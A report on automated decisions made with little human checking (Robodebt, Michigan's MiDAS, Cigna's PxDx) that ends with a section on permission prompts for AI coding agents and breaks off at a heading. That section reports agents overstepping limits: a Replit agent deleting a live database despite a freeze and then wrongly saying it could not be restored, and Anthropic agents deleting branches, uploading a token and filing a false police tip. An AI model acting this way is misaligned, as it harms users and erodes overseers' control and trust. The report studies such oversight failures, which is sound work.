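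A company could test a fast approval route by opening it to some departments a few months before others and comparing the two groups' use of personal AI accounts. Many companies would struggle to measure the result. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Organisations lose sight of employee AI use, report finds* that in a survey of 750 business leaders by the software company AvePoint, 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether staff were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. The company would also need to ask staff anonymously what they do on their phones, because its network records would show the same fall whether people had stopped using personal accounts or only stopped using them on company computers.

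## Automated benefit debts in Australia and Michigan: what happened without human checks

In the 2010s, Australia's federal government and the US state of Michigan removed most of the human checks from decisions that people on benefits owed money. Computer programs compared two sets of records and turned mismatches into debts or, in Michigan, findings of fraud. The programs produced false debts and false accusations, and the people who received them mostly had to find the mistakes themselves.

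### How Australian officials used to check

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings reduce the payment. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared these reports with what employers told the tax office. An employer could give the tax office one total for a whole year, so a mismatch did not necessarily mean the department had overpaid anyone.

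A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to appear, reported on the department's methods in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. In earlier years, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the ones with the largest differences and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient to explain the difference. If that did not settle it, the officer required the employer to say exactly what it had paid and when. The department could demand money only after these checks.

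The department left most of the matches unexamined. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a November 2014 internal email in which an official wrote that the department had received 260,000 matches for one year and could review about 30,000 of the riskiest. Colleagues had counted 866,857 unexamined matches for the three tax years from 2010 to 2013. At 20,000 a year, clearing them would have taken 43 years.

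### What Robodebt removed

The department responded with an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 20,000 notices a week |
| Who established what the person had earned | An officer, from the file, the recipient and the employer | The recipient, online |
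| If the recipient did not explain the difference | The officer asked the employer for details | The program spread the employer's total evenly over the period and raised a debt |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

At 20,000 a week, the program could get through the backlog in 43 weeks instead of 43 years.

The burden of proof moved to the recipients, who had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, and told officers to direct recipients to the website. It also added a 10% penalty to debts without having evidence that the person had broken any reporting rule.

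Many people never replied. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and in the pilots only about 40% made contact. Replying could also harm people. The letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings, and those who truthfully confirmed an annual total were not warned that the program would average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

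### The averaging error

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses the job and lives on benefits until June. The person earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13. If the employer's return covers the whole year, the program divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight. The person correctly reported no income in the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the program counts A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for each one, or A$13,000 in total.

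The size of the false debt depends on the rules of the benefit. For example, a hypothetical benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the program would bill a person who owes nothing for A$5,850, plus a penalty of A$585.

Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the program would then have put A$2,000 in each of the right fortnights. But people who claim benefits often have irregular work. The method suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission.

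Averaging can also make a debt too small, by moving some of a person's earnings out of the fortnights in which they claimed benefits. But the department's own analysis of the 866,857 records, cited by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that averaging increased debts by 13% overall.

Australian law based each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, so that help arrived when people needed it. An average of their earnings could not prove a debt without other evidence, so a debt based only on an average was unlawful even if the amount was about right.

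The program had simpler faults too. It sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income the person had already declared. An officer reading the file could well have noticed either error. But according to a whistleblower's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department did not allow officers to check the program's results against evidence recipients or employers had already supplied.

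### Why warnings did not stop it

Officials identified the legal problem before the scheme started. At the end of October 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked for internal advice on the idea. A week later a policy official replied that averaging did not comply with the law, and that the department could not let debts calculated this way reach a tribunal. In December an in-house lawyer gave a similar warning in one sentence. Two officials who attended early meetings later told the anti-corruption investigators that they had found the idea laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but neither told Human Services this at the time.

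In February 2015, a brief to ministers said that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March no longer mentioned averaging and stated that it needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging.

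Ministers reviewed the scheme as one of 51 proposals in a single submission. Scott Morrison, the minister who presented it and later Australia's prime minister, told the investigators that he had relied on the departments' paperwork. They accepted this, reasoning that no minister working at that pace could re-examine every item on a checklist. The people approving the proposal had little chance of discovering that the checklist contained a wrong answer.

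Officials also counted on appeals to correct mistakes. One witness recalled a consensus in 2014 that internal reviews and appeals dealt effectively with the risk of inaccurate debts. But an appeal helps only people who know about the debt, suspect that it is wrong and can work out why. The notices did not explain the calculation. Some recipients appealed, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services then recalculated each appellant's debt but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not take the rulings to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the point. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

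In December 2016, newspapers and social media carried many stories of people who had received false debts, some of whom first heard of them from debt collectors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman asked about earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address it. The anti-corruption investigators found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

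The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information available. Ministers and departments then cited the report against critics for more than two years. The report was probably worse than no inquiry, because it made later complaints easier to dismiss.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. Nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it. The following year two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the second case and announced in November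 that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

### Refunds, settlements and findings about officials

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts, about A$2.5 billion in total. Recipients also brought a class action. The Federal Court approved a first settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. After an appeal, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay more. The court approved an additional A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share the additional sum, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each.

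Money can't repair all of the harm. Some people went without food, and the Royal Commission knew of a number who had taken their own lives after the department accused them of owing money. It found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but not to a review of the scheme. The departments had also treated the tribunal's rulings as problems with individual cases.

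In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of those breaches. The anti-corruption investigation that ended in March 2026 examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, and none by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. Investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not hear key admissions the investigation had obtained.

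### Did savings targets drive the removal of checks?

According to the Royal Commission, cutting human involvement was critical to Robodebt's predicted savings. Public servants, it said, went to remarkable lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme. A draft brief from January 2015 predicted that the scheme's savings would more than cover the cost of all the other proposals in the brief.

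Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. Each remaining file was likely to be worth less, and having an officer contact the recipient and the employer might cost more than a small debt would bring in. The plan to pursue this backlog therefore looked worthwhile only if staff did almost no checking. Senior managers later measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

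The savings forecast also suggests that averaging was essential to the scheme. It fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion after the word "averaging" disappeared from the proposal. The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the method had changed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission gives more prominence to other causes: ignorance of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme, the branch's failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and a senior official who put unreasonable pressure on staff. It also quotes the judge who approved the first settlement, who preferred to explain the affair as "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. These explanations are compatible with a savings target, since a target can create the deadline and the pressure, but they make it less likely that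 the target alone was enough. A department with the same target and competent legal advice might have dropped averaging or asked Parliament to change the law.

The savings never reached the forecast. Human Services had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

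### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and accused people of dishonesty. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people whose claims for unemployment benefit did not match their employers' records. A mismatch can suggest an overpayment, but fraud also requires an intention to deceive, which neither record shows.

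MiDAS used a questionnaire to fill this gap. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a ruling in a lawsuit by accused claimants, the program sent multiple-choice questions and allowed ten days for a reply. Certain answers automatically led to a finding of fraud. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit appeal ruling in the same dispute, records that failing to return the questionnaire also led to a fraud finding. A claimant who had moved house and missed the questionnaire could therefore be recorded as having committed fraud. The program could then start collecting the money from their tax refunds and wages.

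Michigan Public (2015) reported that the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone who supposedly received $1,000 too much would owe $5,000 before interest. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The state's own reviews showed that most of the program's fraud findings were wrong, so the increase was not mainly due to the program finding fraud that staff had missed.

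The commonly quoted error rate of 93% comes from a partial review in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases the state had reviewed were not fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives figures for all the findings that claimants had not appealed, which allow a fairer comparison. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows.

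| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed | About 34,200 | About 9,900 |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong. An investigator could ask why the records differed and drop the case if the claimant had a good explanation. This probably prevented many false accusations.

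The size of the effect is much less certain, because the agency did not send cases to investigators at random. The cases it referred may have looked more like fraud from the start, which would exaggerate the benefit of human review. The investigators also knew that the program had flagged the claimant, and automation bias may have led them to confirm findings they would have rejected without that knowledge. This would make them less useful than independent reviewers.

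The review also left out every case that an investigator had cleared, because it covered only findings of fraud. About 12,650 of the investigators' findings survived the review. If only 15% of the accusations they looked into had been sound, as with the computer's, they would have started with at least 84,000 cases and cleared about 62,000 of them. That would be a very large number for an agency that made roughly 68,000 fraud findings in the whole period, so the investigators probably had stronger cases to begin with, or collected evidence that helped their findings survive the later review.

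A reversal did not always mean the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% is therefore an error rate for fraud accusations, not for debts.

Appeals did little to make up for the missing checks. Claimants resolved 4,955 findings through appeals, about 7% of the total, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

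Michigan also had a financial motive. The University of Michigan (2024) lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS, along with improving efficiency and reducing fraud. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M*. This growth shows that false accusations were profitable for a time, but it doesn't show that officials wanted them to be false. The state stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015, refunded more than $20.8 million after the reviews, and later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

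### When the rule itself is wrong

The reasons for the Michigan reversals are more informative about the limits of human review than the 44% figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, about halfway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the original decision had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a three-month quarter.

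This is Robodebt's error on a smaller scale. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging gives $500 for every week, including the eight on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20% instead of 47.5%. Staff involvement may well have prevented other kinds of mistake, but it did not stop this one, probably because averaging was the agency's normal practice.

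Australia had similar evidence before it automated the reviews. In the 2015 trials, staff handled the cases by hand but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond. The Royal Commission concluded from the pilot that, at full scale, about 60% of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging.

The officers who had checked files in earlier years did better because they obtained different evidence. In the example of the A$26,000 earner, an officer who asked the employer for dates would have seen at once that the job ended in December. An officer with only the annual total and an instruction to divide it by 26 would have confirmed the false debt, however carefully they read the file. In the formula for harmful items getting through, c, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful item, is close to zero for an error that the reviewer's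 own instructions require. Hiring more reviewers or giving each one fewer cases would not raise it. (A doctor who signs an insurance denial without opening the file is a different problem, since reading it might have changed the decision.)

Restoring the old checks would therefore have prevented many of the false debts only if officers had also regained the power to look beyond averaged income. If they had merely approved the program's calculations, the scheme would still have been unlawful.

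A faulty rule needs its own review before anyone applies it to thousands of people. For Robodebt, the policy official's advice took a week, far less than it would take to read even one week's notices. The advice failed because the official could not stop the proposal and it did not reach those who could. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules behind automated decisions so that outside experts can examine them, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on social security. It also recommended that the version of a proposal sent to Cabinet ministers have attached any legal advice on whether it requires new legislation. The government had adopted this last recommendation by February 2026. If it had applied in 2015, ministers should have received the lawyer's one-sentence warning with the proposal.

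## Health insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

Robodebt and Michigan's fraud program issued decisions that no official had examined. To prevent this in health insurance, many American states require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed these refusals in batches, at a recorded average of 1.2 seconds each.

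Health plans generally pay only for treatment that is "medically necessary". A clerk can check whether a patient's cover had expired, but deciding whether the patient needed a blood test takes clinical knowledge. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, an insurer, handled claims. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect insurers' doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use their own expertise. This applies only to refusals, so an insurer can pay a claim without anyone reading it.

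### How Cigna's system sorts claims

Cigna calls its claim review system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether that diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign a denial. The software sends a medical director at most 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

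Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed PxDx after Cigna asked him in 2010 to look for savings. Until then, a nurse typically screened a doubtful claim before a medical director reviewed it. A denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay a small bill than to refuse it. The review requirement therefore protected patients with small claims, even when no doctor read those claims, until PxDx removed most of the cost of a denial.

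ProPublica reports that Cigna decided in 2014 to add a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, Cigna paid for the test whatever the diagnosis. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of a conventional review. As with Robodebt's backlog, these denials were worth making only if staff spent almost no time on them.

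### What an average of 1.2 seconds reveals

According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. Three doctors accounted for most of them, with about 121,000, 80,000 and 63,000 denials. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim shows little about how long the doctor spent on any one claim. At that rate, a batch of 50 takes a minute. The doctor could have spent the whole minute on one puzzling claim and approved the other 49 denials unread, or glanced at all 50.

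But the average does limit how many claims the doctors can have read properly. They spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials, or about 1.2 seconds each. If a careful review takes t seconds, they can have carefully reviewed at most a fraction 1.2/t of the claims, and that many only if they spent no time on the rest.

| Time needed for a careful review | Largest possible share of claims that received it |
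|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 4% |
| 1 minute | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% |

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, but did not give another figure. Even without timing data, the number of denials suggests that reviews were short. A doctor who did nothing else for two months of full-time work, about 340 hours, could have spent about ten seconds on each of 121,000 claims.

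Cigna defends PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It says the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the claims Cigna receives. The patient has already had the treatment, so a denial affects only who pays. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient and can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code.

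These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them at once. However, a former Cigna executive, Ron Howrigon, told ProPublica that the company had been paying all these claims before PxDx. If so, PxDx changed what Cigna paid mainly by adding denials.

Cigna also says that PxDx does not use artificial intelligence, and matching codes against a list is much simpler than machine learning. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", which is harder to accept, since the word ordinarily covers any fixed procedure for computing a result. The distinction matters little for the quality of the review, because a doctor with a second or two for each claim could not check the work of a simple program or a sophisticated one.

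### How many denials were wrong?

The speed of the reviews doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list was accurate, a doctor who signed without reading would usually have been right.

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna wrongly refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. A reviewer from outside Cigna then read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so access to them was not enough to correct the mistake.

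Few patients appeal. One Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean about 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. Even if every appeal succeeded, the results would not show whether the other 285,000 denials were correct. Howrigon said many patients grumble about a bill of this size but pay it.

Some members of Congress suspected a high error rate. In a letter asking Cigna for documents, reported by ProPublica, the chair of a House committee cited figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public Medicare programme. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. But these denials were refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be used to estimate the error rate of PxDx denials.

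### Why the signature was not a check

Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject PxDx claims without examining them. In the joint report, Cigna said the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy, and other basic information submitted with the claim. But the software had already compared the codes with the policy, and a doctor who repeated the comparison would get the same answer. Cigna did not list the patient's medical record, which might explain a mismatch between the codes and the policy. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims did not even include the patient's race or gender.

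The doctors also had little reason to disagree with the software. Each month they received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and a doctor who stopped to request a patient's file would have looked slower than colleagues who did not. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and the scorecard is not evidence that they received bonuses for denying them.

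Here, the harmful items in the formula for what gets through review are wrongful denials. Every denial went to a doctor, so f was 1, but c was probably close to zero. A PxDx signature had no side benefit for the patient, unlike the British approval boards, which rejected almost nothing but could at least prevent clashes. The signature let Cigna issue a denial that appeared to comply with the rules. A former executive told ProPublica that some people at Cigna thought the practice might fall into a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers approved it.

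### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. By 2024, six plaintiffs alleged that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their claims without a genuine medical review. Cigna (2024) asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that three of the six had never had a claim denied through PxDx.

The main ruling is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The judge examined evidence only on whether PxDx had been used on those three plaintiffs' claims.

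| Question | Decision in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Did PxDx deny the claims of the three disputed plaintiffs? | No. Cigna provided evidence that it had not, and the plaintiffs offered none in reply |
| Did the plaintiffs show that their plans required Cigna to pay? | No. They did not identify the relevant terms of their plans |
| Would using PxDx break a promise that a medical director decides what is necessary? | Yes, if the allegations are true |
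| Would it break California's rule that only a qualified professional may deny a claim as unnecessary? | Yes, if the allegations are true |

Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions, using PxDx as a tool. The judge replied that a plan's promise of a decision by a medical director does not mean an algorithm can decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. By this reasoning, a doctor's signature alone would not satisfy the plan or the California rule. But the 1.2-second figure is still unproven, and the judge did not find that Cigna had broken the law.

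The case has since moved slowly. An August *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the judge to set a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027. The evidence will also be used in a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

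### What newer rules require of the reviewer

The California Legislature responded with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. Part of it repeated existing law. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, state law already left decisions about medical necessity to licensed professionals who were competent to judge the clinical issues. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case relied on that older rule, and repeating it would have changed nothing if Cigna's reading of it had been right.

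The more useful addition is that the professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records, as Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised By Health Care* reports. The law applies to algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* notes, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. According to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*, the law also appears to cover reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx reviews take place.

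Other states followed, including Arizona. Its 2025 law requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State insurance laws generally don't apply to plans in which an employer pays its workers' claims itself, because the federal Department of Labor regulates those plans.

In January 2026, Medicare began its own pilot, called WISeR, which introduced prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for selected services in six states. Technology companies use AI to help screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves.

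| | California's SB 1120 | Arizona's 2025 law | Medicare's WISeR pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Medical director | Licensed clinician |
| Information | Patient's history and records | Individual review of each denial | Documents that the provider submits |
| Independence | Software may not make the decision | Independent judgement, not just another source's recommendation | Software may not refuse a request, but the screening company profits from savings |
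| Minimum time per review | None | None | None |

All three allow the reviewer to work for an organisation with a financial interest in the result. In van Terheyden's case, the only reviewer who found the test justified was the one from outside Cigna. One case can't show that outside reviewers are generally better, but the question is important because of WISeR's payment terms. A fall in Medicare's spending would not answer it, because careful and careless reviewers can both save money by refusing treatment.

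None of the three sets a minimum review time. California instead gives insurers a maximum of five business days for standard requests, 72 hours for urgent ones, and 30 days for reviews after treatment, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). These limits protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few doctors could meet them by having its doctors read less of each request.

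The same article reports that the state will audit insurers' denial rates. Those audits alone might not catch a system like PxDx, whose denials were less than 1% of Cigna's claims. An auditor who divided each doctor's working hours by the number of denials they signed would have seen at once how little time they spent on each one.

### The cost of reading every claim

Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Employers and patients would eventually pay for this through higher premiums, and Cigna says it passes PxDx's savings on to its clients. Reviewing every routine claim would also delay payment for the large majority that Cigna now pays at once. If doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 5 million claims in those two months, Cigna would have needed more than 1,200 doctors working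 full time.

But the laws require a doctor only for denials. Giving five minutes to each of the 300,000 denied claims would have taken about 74 full-time doctors and would not have delayed the other 4.7 million. This is still expensive for bills of a few hundred dollars, and obtaining patients' records could make the cost much higher. Cigna might instead pay many of the claims, as it did before PxDx, including some for tests that patients did not need.

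An easier option is to ask the doctor's office for a missing or corrected diagnosis code before denying the claim. Cigna already accepts corrected codes after a denial, so the software could send the request as soon as it found a mismatch. This would settle simple coding errors without a medical judgement. Cigna's doctors could then spend their time reading the patients' records for the remaining claims.

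## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Unlike Cigna's medical directors, who signed refusals of other people's claims, a programmer who uses an AI coding agent reviews actions on their own computer. The programmer has to wait during the review and suffers if a harmful action gets through. In an experiment with 1,053 people, fewer than one in seven refused a dangerous command, even though this personal stake ought to make reviewers careful.

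A coding agent combines a language model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that acts on the text. If a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model might write a request to read a file, and the program reads the file and returns its contents. The model then proposes an edit, then a command to rerun the test, and continues until the test passes. Because the program carries out every step, it can pause before any of them and show the user a permission prompt with the exact command to approve or refuse.

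In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asked for permission by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). The agent has the user's access, so a bad command can do anything the user could. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering paper from the same month, lists examples from an internal incident log. Agents had deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent pursued the user's goal but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behaviour. Agents can also misjudge what a command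 will affect, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection).

### When nothing stops the agent

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) quoted one of the instructions, which was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

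These instructions looked like an approval gate but were only text in a conversation. The model produced destructive commands anyway, and nothing between the model and the database blocked them. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

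Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its undo tools, and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Separating the databases is the strongest of the three measures because it works even if the model acts against its instructions and the user doesn't notice. Narrower access would also have limited what Amazon's Kiro agent could do.

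A year later, agents at Anthropic took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes these cases and rates their real-world impact as minimal. In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

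The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In a separate evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but, as at Replit, no technical control enforced that instruction. The model submitted several forms because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

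A person who saw the police form would almost certainly have stopped it. Without that check, Anthropic didn't find the mistake until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions without anyone having to read forms.

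### How users respond to prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives figures on how users respond to permission prompts.

| What Claude Code users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans |
| Wrote a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
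| Turned prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, at least once | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The rules in the third row are often very broad. About 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts with a program that runs code, such as Python. A Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere, so such a rule approves nearly everything in advance. The user may have only wanted to stop being asked about a test script.

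All these ways of avoiding prompts are overrides, not workarounds, because the product offers them, but they still let work skip human review. OpenAI found a similar pattern with its coding agent, Codex, which let users choose between frequent prompts and a "Full Access" mode with none. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the restrictions frustrated users, who switched to Full Access and so lost protection against harmful actions of every kind.

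The 62% figure is harder to interpret than the 25% because it combines people who turned off every prompt with people who once clicked "don't ask again", perhaps for something harmless. Even the 25% probably includes some sensible choices. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, recommends turning prompts off only in isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can do little damage. Some of these sessions may have run there.

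The approval rate is ambiguous, as it was for the British change boards. Anthropic thinks a rate of 97% suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, but accepts that most of the commands are safe. In March it had put the rate at 93%. The rise could mean that users had become less careful, the models had improved, or the mix of users had changed.

Approval rates can be very high even without fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex ran 9,280 of them within its sandbox, a restricted area that limits what commands can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and approved 713, or 99%. That is a larger share than Claude Code's users approved, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the two products require approval for different things.

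### Reviewing a plan or reviewing each step

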